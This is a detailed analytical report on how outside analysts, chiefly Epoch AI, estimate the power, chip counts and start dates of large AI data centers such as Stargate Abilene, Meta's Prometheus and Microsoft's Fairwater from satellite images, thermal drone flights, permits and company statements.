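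In December 2026 Musk forecast that capacity would double in about 30 days. If this refers to IT power, xAI would have to add about 1,250 MW in a month, or 42 MW a day. The fastest growth in Epoch AI's timeline for the site is 456 MW between the images of April 6 and June 15, or 6.5 MW a day. Epoch AI's August plan for the third building included three more cooling arrays like the existing ones, but Epoch AI thought xAI might still need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 GW. Doubling capacity would take far more cooling than that, and most of it would have to stand outdoors, where analysts could count it in satellite images.

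## Stargate Abilene: buildings that looked finished before they were running

The mistakes about OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, were about when the buildings started running. The size of each building was never much in doubt, whereas at Colossus 2 outsiders and the company disagreed mainly about size.

The campus has eight buildings, each designed for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips. Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Because the buildings are alike, an analyst can watch one from land clearing to operation and then look for the same signs at the next.

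The table lists the dates from Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, starting with land clearing on May 31, 2024.

| Buildings | What the pictures showed | Epoch AI's date for "operational" | IT power, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chillers in place on June 28, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | Construction trucks on September 26, 2025; as finished as Building 1 by January 15, 2026 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW |
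| 3 and 4 | Outwardly complete on March 24, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | Roofed by late July 2026, not confirmed as running | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | Roofed by late July 2026, not confirmed as running | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW |

Epoch AI inferred these dates from pictures, state filings and company statements, because no outside observer saw the chips start up. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

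### Judging whether a building runs

A building without chillers can't cool tens of thousands of chips, so missing chillers show that it isn't fully running. Once the chillers are installed, it is hard to tell from them when the building will be fully running. Building 1 had its chillers about three months before it reached that point. Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment by January 15, 2026, and Epoch AI thought it was on track to run within three months. It took more than four, according to Epoch AI's later dating. Building 6 still had no chillers on March 24, 2026, and Oracle had delivered it by September 10, less than six months later.

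Vehicles are a weaker clue. In the picture of September 26, 2025, many cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it. Epoch AI concluded, apparently correctly, that only Building 1 was finished. But most of the cars at Abilene in 2025 probably belonged to construction workers, and a full car park beside one building might serve the one next door. According to an internal fact sheet (Oracle, 2025) hosted on a Texas congressman's website, more than 6,400 construction workers were on the site every day, while the campus and a planned expansion would have nearly 1,700 permanent jobs in total.

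**State building filings** are less reliable than their exact dates suggest. Builders in Texas register projects with the Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR) and state when they expect to finish the rooms, which must then be filled with working computers. Epoch AI's date for Building 2, December 24, is the expected completion date of "four (4) data hall spaces" and an office in one such filing. The January picture fits that date, but it would fit many others too. The date in a filing for Building 4 had already passed by March 24, but Epoch AI now thinks the building was not yet fully running that day.

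Substations limit how much grid power a site can take. Epoch AI judged that an existing 200 MW substation could power Buildings 1 and 2 in September 2025, when a new 1 GW substation was still unfinished. That judgment is a little generous by Epoch's own figures. At 147 MW of total facility power each, the two buildings could need 294 MW on a hot day, though they would average 176 to 235 MW, or 60 to 80% of capacity. The site also had five gas turbines in place by then, so the substation could probably run both buildings with some help. An analyst who looked only at grid equipment would therefore have had trouble telling whether one building was running or two. Images also can't show whether a finished substation has been switched on.

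Heat is the best evidence that a building is running, since an idle one gives off very little. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from about early December 2025, describes a thermal drone flight over the campus. Every cooling module the drone filmed at Buildings 1 and 2 was warm, and the warmth was even across each building. This suggests that Epoch AI's date for Building 2 is somewhat late. Chip deliveries also suggest this. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports that Abilene had received more than 96,000 Nvidia chips by the time of Oracle's results that December, almost enough to fill two buildings.

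SynMax goes too far, though, in calling the heat "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". Cooling equipment also warms up while engineers test a building, as SynMax expected to see later at Buildings 3 and 4. The even heat at Building 2 makes testing less likely, but a training run and a long test at high load can look the same in a thermal image.

A flight in late autumn also can't show when the heat began. SynMax dates both buildings to July 31, 2025, based on the industry database Industrial Information Resources. Oracle's fact sheet contradicts this, listing one Abilene building as "up and running" on September 23 and seven as still under construction. The fact sheet agrees with Epoch AI's reading of the cars and trucks, and Epoch AI doesn't list it as a source, so the match is a small success for the satellite method.

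The fact sheet also casts doubt on a speed record. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe finished the first two buildings within 12 months of starting vertical construction, the fastest pace Cleanview had measured. Crusoe did announce on September 30 that the first phase, made up of those two buildings, was live. But if only Building 1 was running a week earlier, the record probably belongs to that building alone.

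### Ten turbines, mostly cold

Hot turbines are a poor guide to whether the Abilene data center is running, although they were the best sign that xAI was using its power plants at Memphis and Southaven. The Abilene site has ten gas turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 360 MW. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates their construction from December 2024 to January 2026, using satellite images.

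SynMax saw exhaust from one of the ten turbines. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* (Simon, 2026) includes a thermal image from late March 2026 that again showed one running. The turbines average 36 MW each, so one could supply only a small part of the power that two full buildings use.

These two snapshots, almost four months apart, fit Oracle's account that the campus draws mainly on the grid and will eventually keep the turbines for backup. They fit less well with Cleanview's suggestion that the turbines might be the primary supply for early training runs. Oracle had two buildings in use at the time, but someone who judged the campus by its cold turbines would have concluded that it was nearly idle.

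### Why 147 MW

Epoch AI had six figures for the power of the Abilene campus, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They worked out to between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the "most trustworthy and consistent" figure.

It plainly didn't take an average of the two ends, which would be about 165 MW. The choice is easier to understand with some public numbers for the site. These sums may not be the ones Epoch AI did, but they use its standard peak PUE of 1.4 and its 1.14 for IT equipment outside the AI servers:

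- From the campus total: 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings = 150 MW
- From IT power: 103 MW × 1.4 = 144 MW
- From the chips: 50,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 = 152 MW

The 103 MW is Crusoe's figure for the IT power of one building. SpaceX's securities filing implies the 1.91 kilowatts for the same generation of chip at Colossus 2. All three results are within 4% of 147 MW, so a source that gave 190 MW would have looked like an outlier. It may have counted spare equipment.

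The 1.2 GW, 103 MW and 50,000-chip figures all come from the developer, Crusoe, so their close agreement mainly shows that its plan is internally consistent. The outdoor equipment is better evidence that Crusoe built what it had announced, although estimates based on it have a wider margin of error.

Crusoe's figure was also public early. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood wrote in notes that the first two buildings were still under construction and were billed as a 206 MW development, or 103 MW each.

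An older version of Epoch AI's satellite archive, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), gives 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, or about 105 MW each. Epoch AI probably derived this from total facility power, since dividing 147 MW per building by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives the same result. The current entry gives 412 MW for the same four buildings, or 103 MW each. This implies a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for air-cooled chillers in a Texas summer.

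SynMax lists 120 MW per building without saying whether this is IT power or total facility power. The figure is about a sixth too high for IT power and almost a fifth too low for total facility power. Eight such buildings would total 960 MW, well short of the 1.2 GW SynMax gives for the whole campus.

### The stage that Epoch AI withdrew

On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that Abilene was "already operating" at an estimated 0.6 GW of total facility power. That matches four buildings at 147 MW each, or 588 MW. The report showed the site in the March 24 satellite image, where Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete. Epoch AI's timeline listed them as running from April 1.

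Five days later Oracle posted, "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational." Epoch AI read this as IT power, which is almost certainly right, because two buildings have 206 MW of IT power. If Oracle had meant total facility power, 200 MW would have covered one building and about a third of another.

According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected its timeline the same day, moving the 600 MW stage from April 1 to late May and, after a review, Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Total facility power was now expected to rise from about 300 MW to 600 MW by the end of May. The entry also gives Oracle's figure of 200 MW, but that is a different measure, so the two figures don't mean that power was expected to triple.

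The newsletter version of the report, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), has a dated note explaining the change, and its headline figure is now 0.3 GW. But the paragraph on Abilene still includes the old claim of "an estimated four of the eight buildings already operational".

In its current entry, Epoch AI notes that the March 24 image shows fewer cars beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, and treats this as a sign that they may still have been starting up. This difference was visible before April 17, but it was too weak to settle the matter alone. The complete roofs and chillers obscured its significance, which became clear after a company's statement.

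Oracle's post was not especially strong evidence either. The company had used nearly the same words six weeks earlier, in March. Asianet Newsable's *Oracle says flagship data center expansion on track* quotes its statement that Abilene "remains on schedule, with 200MW already operational". Oracle was then defending itself against reports that a 600 MW expansion of the site had fallen through, and Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds that shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about the buildout. Oracle would hardly have left out two finished buildings if it could have mentioned them. But someone could have copied an old number into the April post, so Epoch AI was taking a modest risk by relying on it.

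Epoch AI based the replacement date on rules of thumb. Because Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in March, it assumed they needed only another month after Oracle's post to start operating. This also roughly matched the 16 months Building 1 had taken from land clearing to operation.

### What the chip deliveries show

Oracle's later figures provide a check on both dates. On June 10, 2026, the company reported its results for the quarter that ended in May. Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* put deliveries at Abilene at 42% of total capacity, equivalent to 3.4 buildings or 346 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that 412 MW was running from May 23, which was 19% too high if nothing ran before Oracle delivered it.

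The numbers of chips tell the same story in more detail. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk on the September 10 call. Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the quarter from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. The earlier quarter's deliveries were therefore about 69,000. Adding the 96,000 from the previous December gives:

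96,000 + 69,000 + 131,000 = 296,000 GPUs

Six buildings with 50,000 each would hold 300,000. That leaves about 4,000 for December to February, the one quarter without a figure. The total at the end of May would then have been about 169,000 out of 400,000, or 42%, the same share Oracle gave in June.

If these sums are right, Oracle had delivered only about 100,000 chips by the end of February, enough for Buildings 1 and 2. Buildings 3 and 4 needed another 100,000, and Oracle delivered about 69,000 over the next three months. They could not both have been full on April 1, or even on May 23. Epoch AI was right to withdraw the stage, but its new date was still somewhat early.

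Cleanview found from building permits that Crusoe had planned to finish Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026. In June it reported, citing a Crusoe press release, that they still weren't online. This seems to conflict with Oracle's 42%, which must include more than one whole building beyond the first two. Perhaps the press release was a few weeks out of date, or Crusoe counts a building as online only when all of it is ready.

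The division of the buildings into data halls may also help explain the difference. The state filing for Building 2 lists four halls. If Oracle hands over halls as it fills them, a building can be partly in use for weeks, and any single "operational" date for it is a simplification. An analyst could correctly see heat from one corner of Building 3 while Crusoe was also right to say that the building was unfinished.

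Even a finished building can go offline. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the campus was offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Tom's Hardware describes a winter outage of several days that disrupted the liquid cooling. Drone footage from one of those days might have shown cold chillers on a building full of chips.

### "Delivered", six times 103

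On the September call, Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity", had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI's figure for six buildings is also 618 MW.

The match is exact because both sides multiplied the same number, Crusoe's 103 MW per building. Six buildings come to 618 MW and are 75% of the eight. The only new fact in Oracle's sentence is that it had delivered six buildings. But Oracle pays for the chips and has to power them, and it still used Crusoe's published capacity, so the design had apparently not changed. Oracle's figure is not a measurement of power use, and it doesn't independently test the cooling model or the choice of 147 MW.

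Epoch AI's earlier figure of 105 MW is a slightly better test because it isn't just a copy of the 103 MW figure. Six buildings at 105 MW each come to 630 MW, 2% above Oracle's total. But Epoch AI had seen Crusoe's reports when it chose 147 MW, the figure from which the 105 MW apparently comes.

"Delivered" capacity also isn't necessarily operating. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings. Oracle's percentages closely follow the number of GPUs, which supports this assumption. But OpenAI may need time to bring a new building into regular use, and the call included no figure for how much power the six buildings were drawing.

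Magouyrk also said that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene". This is good evidence that a large part of the campus was running, though the training run might have used only the older buildings.

Epoch AI dates Buildings 5 and 6 to September 10, the day their delivery was announced on the call. Oracle must have finished delivering them by then, but could have done so days or weeks before.

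Oracle's short-range forecast was nearly right. In June the company expected to deliver another 35% of the campus within three months, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*. That would have brought the total to 77%, and the actual figure was 75%. Its longer-range schedule was much less accurate. The September 2025 fact sheet gave mid-2026 as the completion date for all seven remaining buildings, and in March 2026 Oracle was still calling any claim of delay "inaccurate". Epoch AI's original date of July for the last two buildings was about as optimistic as Oracle's.

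### Buildings 7 and 8

Epoch AI now counts all eight buildings as operational, with 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e. It has no company statement or sign of heat for the last two. On March 24, 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 was thought to have started running seven months after that, in April, so Epoch estimated that Building 8 would start in early November.

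The comparison relies on a date that Epoch AI had already abandoned. Epoch AI's timeline now shows Building 3 running from May 23, almost eight months after the September picture. Counting the same interval from March 24 gives November 18 for Building 8. If Building 3 was still partly empty at the end of May, which is consistent with the chip deliveries, the date for Building 8 would be even later.

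Oracle's latest statement also suggests that November 1 was too early. On November 20, 2026, Oracle described the Abilene campus as "nearly complete". This could mean that a few racks or only landscaping remained. But Oracle was eager to reassure investors about its OpenAI contract, and would probably have written "complete" if it had handed over all eight buildings. By then, it had probably delivered at least 618 MW, but not all of the other 206 MW.

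Even so, Abilene is well ahead of OpenAI's other large projects in Texas. LongPort's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*, which draws on SynMax's satellite analysis, reported in April 2026 that Abilene was the only one expected to finish that year.

New construction beside the campus could make later pictures harder to interpret. Microsoft has taken over the neighbouring 900 MW expansion that OpenAI gave up, and Crusoe is the developer there too. Trucks and half-built halls at the edge of the site may therefore be unrelated to Buildings 7 and 8. Oracle normally reports its next quarter in December. If it gives a percentage, as it did in June and September, that would show how much of the last two buildings it had delivered.

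## Meta's Prometheus: tents, a corrected estimate and infrared drone video

Prometheus, Meta's AI cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is harder to measure than Abilene because its buildings don't follow a standard design. Meta has put its chips in its own permanent data centers, in buildings owned by the developers QTS and Vantage, and in long fabric tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the database entry for the site, lists 27 buildings, 18 of them tents, spread along the full length of a business park.

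Nearby data centers make Prometheus harder to assess. Meta has been in the park since 2017 and for years used its site for ordinary web traffic. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025) gives the site's size as 740 acres. Google has a campus across the road, as the title of Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* indicates. An analyst who has counted all the cooling equipment in the park still has to work out which company owns it and whether it cools AI chips or the servers behind Facebook.

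### How outsiders found the tents

SemiAnalysis published satellite pictures of the tents on July 11, 2025. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) described them as very light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no diesel generators, so a search for the usual combination of outdoor equipment could have missed them. SemiAnalysis got the name Prometheus from sources inside Meta. It also wrote that it believed a network would link the scattered sites into one cluster, which the pictures didn't show.

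Three days later Mark Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in a post. Quartz's *Meta pitches AI data center tents* reports that he cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that Meta would be the first lab with a cluster of more than a gigawatt. His post doesn't confirm the cluster's size, since he was quoting an outsider who had been talking to Meta's staff.

Meta confirmed the tents, which it calls "rapid deployment structures". Zuckerberg described them in an interview, and a Meta spokesperson told the magazine Fast Company that some were going up at New Albany. Fast Company's *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers* describes waterproof fabric over an aluminium frame.

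Cleanview later found the tents in city permits as well as satellite images. *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, by Cleanview, reports that Meta started building five tents of about 125,000 square feet each between April and June of 2026. The year is probably a mistake for 2025, because Epoch AI describes a January 2026 image in which five tents already had roofs and another five had equipment beside them.

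The two groups' counts agree well where they overlap. In the northern part of the site, Cleanview saw 11 tents on May 5, 2026, ten of them apparently complete. Epoch AI saw 12 on May 18, ten of them with roofs.

### Five old buildings and a tent

Epoch AI's serious mistake was about what some of the buildings contained. In a history of its infrastructure published in September 2025, Meta wrote that it had emptied five production data centers and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100 chips in them, but didn't give their location (Meta, 2025). Epoch AI assumed they were the five older Meta buildings in New Albany. Epoch AI also counted the first tent on the site as AI capacity.

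On April 10, 2026, Epoch AI removed all six after an industry expert familiar with the project said that the 129,000 chips were not in those five buildings and that the first tent was not for AI. The projected total for the finished site fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. That drop is consistent with removing the six buildings, which would have had roughly 158,000 H100e between them. The H100s made up 129,000 of that, and the tent would have added about 29,000, based on Epoch AI's figures for the remaining tents.

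Better pictures wouldn't have helped. Meta's traditional buildings have a power supply in the low tens of megawatts, and in 2023 the company designed a cluster of 24,000 H100s to use all the power in one such building. Spreading 129,000 chips over five buildings gives:

129,000 ÷ 5 = 25,800 chips per building

That is about as many as the existing power supply could support. A conversion on this scale replaces one load with another of similar size, so it needs no new substation and little or no new outdoor cooling. Even for the hotter Blackwell chips that came later, Meta put the extra cooling equipment indoors, next to the racks. A thermal camera would have shown a warm building both before and after the conversion.

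The number five was weak evidence too, because Meta normally builds in groups of five or more identical buildings. A better clue was that the text described the 129,000 chips as something Meta had already built and Prometheus as "our next AI cluster". Epoch AI could have inferred that the two were separate, though Meta might also have made the older cluster part of the newer one.

The correction may have gone slightly too far. It relies on one unnamed expert, who reportedly said of the older buildings only that they didn't hold those particular 129,000 chips. Meta said in 2025 that Prometheus would use several of its traditional buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account by Meta's engineers, also lists traditional buildings as part of the cluster. In both cases, these may be permanent buildings that Epoch AI still counts. Land clearing for two of those began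 in April 2022, well before Meta changed its designs for AI. But some of the five excluded buildings could hold newer AI chips by now, in which case Epoch AI's total would be too low.

The first tent is probably the one in SemiAnalysis' pictures of July 2025, since few others could have been standing by then. If so, the tent that made Prometheus famous held no AI chips, though SemiAnalysis would still have been right about what Meta was planning.

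### Hot vents and hot turbines

When the other tents would start running depended on two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, which the pipeline company Williams was building for Meta because the local grid couldn't keep up with demand. The utility AEP Ohio expected its transmission lines to take seven to ten years to catch up.

Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* reports that neither plant connects to the grid and that all their power goes to the data center next door. So if the turbines at Socrates South are producing a lot of electricity, something nearby must be using it. This makes them much more informative about power use than the turbines at Abilene, which were mostly cold while two buildings ran on grid power.

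On May 18, 2026, a satellite picture showed five of the six tents beside Socrates South structurally complete. There was still construction around them and at the plant, so Epoch AI didn't count them as operational. It waited for heat, the same evidence that environmental groups had used on xAI's turbines. On August 31, RAAD filmed the site with an infrared drone, and the video showed two things:

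- Turbines with 138.8 MW of nameplate capacity were running at Socrates South, which is rated at 200 MW: 138.8 ÷ 200 = 69%.
- The roof vents were bright on four of the six tents and dark on the other two: 4 ÷ 6 = 67%.

Epoch AI concluded that four tents were operational. The running turbines and warm vents are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Williams could have been testing the turbines, with the electricity going into batteries or test equipment, and the four tents' vents could have been warm because of building work or uneven heating by the sun. But neither a turbine test nor the sun would explain both signs. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each sign were misleading one time in five and the causes were unrelated, both would be misleading at once only one time in 25.

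The causes aren't completely unrelated, because a full-load test of four new tents would heat both the vents and the turbines. So the two signs are strong evidence that a lot of electricity was going into four tents, but somewhat weaker evidence that Meta was doing useful work with it.

The two percentages are close partly by luck. With six tents, the nearest possible results to 67% are 50% and 83%. The turbine percentage also depends on which capacity figure is used. Cleanview lists 30 generating units at each plant, with ratings that add up to 276 MW, and puts the plant's maximum output at 258 MW under design conditions. The official 200 MW figure leaves room for spares. Measured against all the installed equipment, 138.8 MW is only 50%. Dividing by 200 MW is reasonable for comparing the running turbines with the load the plant was built to serve, but the result isn't precise to the nearest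 percent. The evidence still indicates that most of the tents were on and some were off, and the turbine count is consistent with that.

Neither sign measures load. The 138.8 MW is nameplate capacity, and an isolated plant often runs more machines than it needs so that one can fail without cutting off the customer. The vents may also look bright in infrared when a tent is only half full of chips.

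The video also doesn't test Epoch AI's estimate of about 25.7 MW of IT power per tent. Six tents at that figure come to 154 MW, which matches the IT power that 200 MW would support at a peak PUE of 1.3. Epoch AI lists the site's cooling type as unknown, so it apparently worked backwards from the size of the power plant. That method is sensible when there are no fans to count, but it assumes that Meta will use the plant's full capacity.

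### The plant owner's account

Williams (2026) provides a good check on RAAD's reading of the drone video because the company was reporting on its own plant to investors. On its August 4 earnings call, chief executive Chad Zamarin announced that the first 200 MW phase of Socrates had gone into service the week before. The plant had therefore been running for about a month when RAAD filmed it.

The call also suggests that August 31, the day of the flight, is too late a start date for the four tents, which could have started at any time in the preceding weeks. But Epoch AI was right not to date their start to May, when they only looked finished. The northern tents show even more clearly the danger of assuming that tents that look finished are operating. All 12, which represent 308 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's figures, looked complete on August 31, but none had electricity from its gas plant.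 A drone flight on August 19 had found no turbines running at Socrates North, only three small diesel generators.

The tents went up quickly, but waiting for power offset much of the time saved. If Cleanview's permits date from the spring of 2025, the first confirmed tents took 14 to 17 months from the start of work to operation, compared with 16 months for Abilene's first permanent building.

### 471 MW or 676 MW

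Figures from late November 2026 disagree about the site's current capacity. Some give 471 MW of IT power and others 676 MW. Both come from Epoch AI's timeline:

| Date | IT power | Computing capacity | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 76 MW | 87,000 H100e | Little construction at Building 1, cars in its main car park |
| January 18, 2026 | 368 MW | 419,000 H100e | Buildings 2 to 6 fully equipped, ground paved |
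| August 31, 2026 | 471 MW | 536,000 H100e | Infrared video of four tents |
| November 30, 2026 | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | Projection from the gas plants' schedules |
| July 1, 2028 | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 H100e | Projection, with three Vantage buildings and six more tents |

The 471 MW figure is the last one that Epoch AI based on observation. The 676 MW figure, which includes eight more tents, was a forecast when Epoch AI updated the entry on October 2. Readers who see the timeline after November 30 will naturally take the higher figure as current, even if nobody has looked at the tents again.

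Some evidence supports the forecast. RAAD's video from September 8 showed a full set of turbines at Socrates North, installed but not yet running. In August Williams said the second phase was on track for the fourth quarter, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026) reports that by November 2 Zamarin was describing Socrates as coming fully online ahead of schedule. The electricity was probably available by the end of November. The chips may not have been, since two of the six tents at Socrates South were still dark a month after the plant there went into service. The site would have had about 625 MW at the beginning of December if the northern tents filled at the same pace and the last two southern ones had started by then.

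Even the 471 MW figure is less certain than the drone video makes it seem, because the video supports only the 103 MW in the four tents, or 22% of the total. Epoch AI based the other 368 MW, in permanent buildings, on finished equipment, paving and parked cars. Much the same kind of evidence led it to give two Abilene buildings start dates that were too early.

The last six tents depend on a third gas plant, Socrates the Younger. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 340 MW, while Epoch AI's entry gives a maximum of 250 MW. Either would be enough for six tents. Epoch AI calls its date of July 1, 2028 conservative, but it is the earliest date consistent with Argus's report that the plant will start in the second half of that year.

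### Meta's own numbers

On October 19, 2026, Lee and colleagues wrote that the first phase was complete, that Meta had used it to train its Muse models, and that Prometheus comprised "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". The estimate of 536,000 H100e would be about 212,000 chips at 2.53 H100e per chip, the rate Epoch AI uses for this generation of Nvidia hardware. That barely counts as "hundreds of thousands", and almost any higher figure up to a million would also fit, so this is only a loose test of the estimate. Meta's wording is also not always careful. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026), from February, described the finished one-gigawatt cluster as connecting "tens of thousands" of GPUs, which is far too few to use a gigawatt.

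The engineers' account is more useful on the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that the whole site uses Nvidia's B300. Lee and colleagues describe two Nvidia platforms already in use, one of them the slightly older GB200, and a third, Vera Rubin, arriving soon. The GB200 makes little difference to the estimate, because Epoch AI gives it the same computing capacity per chip as the B300. But Epoch AI's projection also has the same computing capacity per megawatt in 2028 as in 2026. If Meta fills the later buildings with newer chips such as Vera Rubin, the power estimate could be right and the H100e estimate much too low.

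Meta's plan for the full site is the hardest number to reconcile with what outsiders have mapped. The engineers expect roughly a million GPUs. In 2025 Meta gave the power of 72 Blackwell GPUs in their racks as about 140 kilowatts:

140 kW ÷ 72 = 1.94 kW per GPU

1,000,000 × 1.94 kW = 1.94 GW

Even without cooling, that is nearly twice the gigawatt Meta had announced for Prometheus, and nearly twice Epoch AI's projection of 1,022 MW, enough for about 460,000 chips of the current kind. Meta may be counting older chips that use less power, including some in buildings that Epoch AI has excluded. Or it may be planning roughly another gigawatt in Ohio that Epoch AI hasn't yet included.

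## Two campuses whose cooling misled or told nothing: Fairwater and New Carlisle

Epoch AI usually estimates a data center's power from its cooling fans. This method gave a badly wrong answer at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, even though the cooling equipment there is easy to see from above. It couldn't be used at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where almost no cooling equipment is visible.

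### Fairwater: fans that looked like cooling towers

The first Fairwater building pumps hot water from its chips to finned heat exchangers along its outside walls. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports that 172 twenty-foot fans cool the fins, and that this sealed loop serves over 90% of the site's capacity. Microsoft did not disclose the number of chips or the expected power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

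Epoch AI first treated the fans as evaporative cooling towers, and its formula gave 1.5 GW. Its staff thought this unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers.

Both kinds of machine have big round fans on top, but a cooling tower gets rid of most of its heat by evaporating water. An air-cooled machine keeps the water inside pipes, so the air can only carry off heat by getting warmer. A kilogram of summer air at 30°C and 50% humidity removes about 10 kilojoules if an air-cooled machine warms it to 40°C, but about 65 if it leaves a tower at 35°C and saturated with vapour.

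The fans at Google's Omaha site show what the mistake does to an estimate. The state permit there implies 7.6 MW for each 5.5-metre tower fan. Fairwater's fans are 6.1 metres across and have 1.23 times the area:

7.6 MW × 1.23 × 172 fans ≈ 1,600 MW

That is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 GW, so the formula was probably sound but applied to the wrong kind of machine. The match is also some evidence about the Omaha caption, which could mean 7.5 or 15 MW per fan. At 15 MW, the same calculation would have given over 3 GW for Fairwater, so the caption is more likely to be wrong than the model, unless Epoch AI has since changed the tower formula.

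Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100 equivalents. If the fans remove 90% of the heat from that power, each removes about 2 MW. For the air to warm by 10°C, it would have to pass through each fan at about 6 metres a second, an ordinary speed for a large industrial fan. At 1.5 GW, the same airflow would have to warm by more than 40°C, and on a hot day the air would leave hotter than the water it was supposed to cool.

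Epoch AI hasn't published its check against building size, but a rough version is easy. The building has about 1.2 million square feet, so 1.5 GW would be 1,250 watts per square foot. Meta's tents in Ohio come to about 206 watts per square foot, based on Epoch AI's figure of 25.7 MW for 125,000 square feet. The revised Fairwater figure works out to 308, which is high but believable for a building designed around the densest Nvidia racks.

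A check like this can easily miss a twofold error, though it catches a fourfold one. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, with each using "around a gigawatt". The current estimate for the first building is only 443 MW of total facility power, at the default peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI warned that its Fairwater figures were more speculative than its others. It isn't clear whether the confusion about cooling towers contributed to the error.

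### What supports 369 MW

Microsoft (2026) announced on June 23 that the first facility was fully operational, but did not give its power capacity. The company's president, Brad Smith, said Wisconsin now had "the world's most powerful supercomputer". By Epoch AI's figures, however, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e by then, about two and a half times Fairwater's computing capacity. Smith may have been using a narrower definition of a supercomputer, and a superlative in a press release is weak evidence that Epoch AI's estimate is wrong.

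The backup generators would have misled an analyst in the other direction. Stantec's *Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024), prepared for Microsoft, lists 39 main generators of 3 MW each at the first data center:

39 × 3 MW = 117 MW

WPR's *Microsoft to use diesel-fired generators as backup power for data centers*, which covers the state's final permits, also reports 39 generators. They could power less than a third of the estimated IT load, so Microsoft presumably plans to keep storage and networks running in a blackout and let most of the AI chips stop.

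SynMax may have made this mistake in *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), which lists the first facility at 114 MW, split between a 72 MW hall and a 42 MW hall. At 3 MW per generator, those figures equal the capacity of exactly 24 and 14 generators, one fewer in total than the permit covers. SynMax doesn't explain the figures, but they look much more like backup capacity than the computers' load.

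The best match for 369 MW comes from Lockwood's notes, *Mount Pleasant*, which give 450 MW for the first Fairwater facility. If that is total facility power, it is within 2% of Epoch AI's 443 MW. The number in the notes comes from elsewhere, though, and Epoch AI may have used the same source. Epoch AI also reports that the grid operator MISO had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026, and acknowledges that this doesn't entirely fit its estimates. Two buildings of 443 MW would need 886 MW. The rest could be for later buildings, or Epoch AI's figure could be too low.

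SynMax's thermal drone flight on August 20 confirmed that the big fan array was giving off heat, but only in some sections. That suggests a partial load two months after Microsoft had called the site fully operational, although spare equipment would look similar and midday sun reduced the thermal contrast. The smaller hall has cooling units on its sides and gave no readable signal from above, so an analyst with only the drone video might have thought it was idle. SynMax counted it as running because Microsoft had said it was.

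Epoch AI uses a Microsoft post to date the building's start to April 16, 2026. In its June release, Microsoft described April as the month of "startup activities", so the building may have reached full operation some weeks later.

### New Carlisle: estimating without fans

Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, its programme of large clusters using its own Trainium chips. The buildings cool the servers directly with outside air. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) describes the design as identical to that of Amazon's ordinary cloud buildings from five years earlier. Air cooling works because Trainium2 servers use less power for their size than Nvidia's newest racks.

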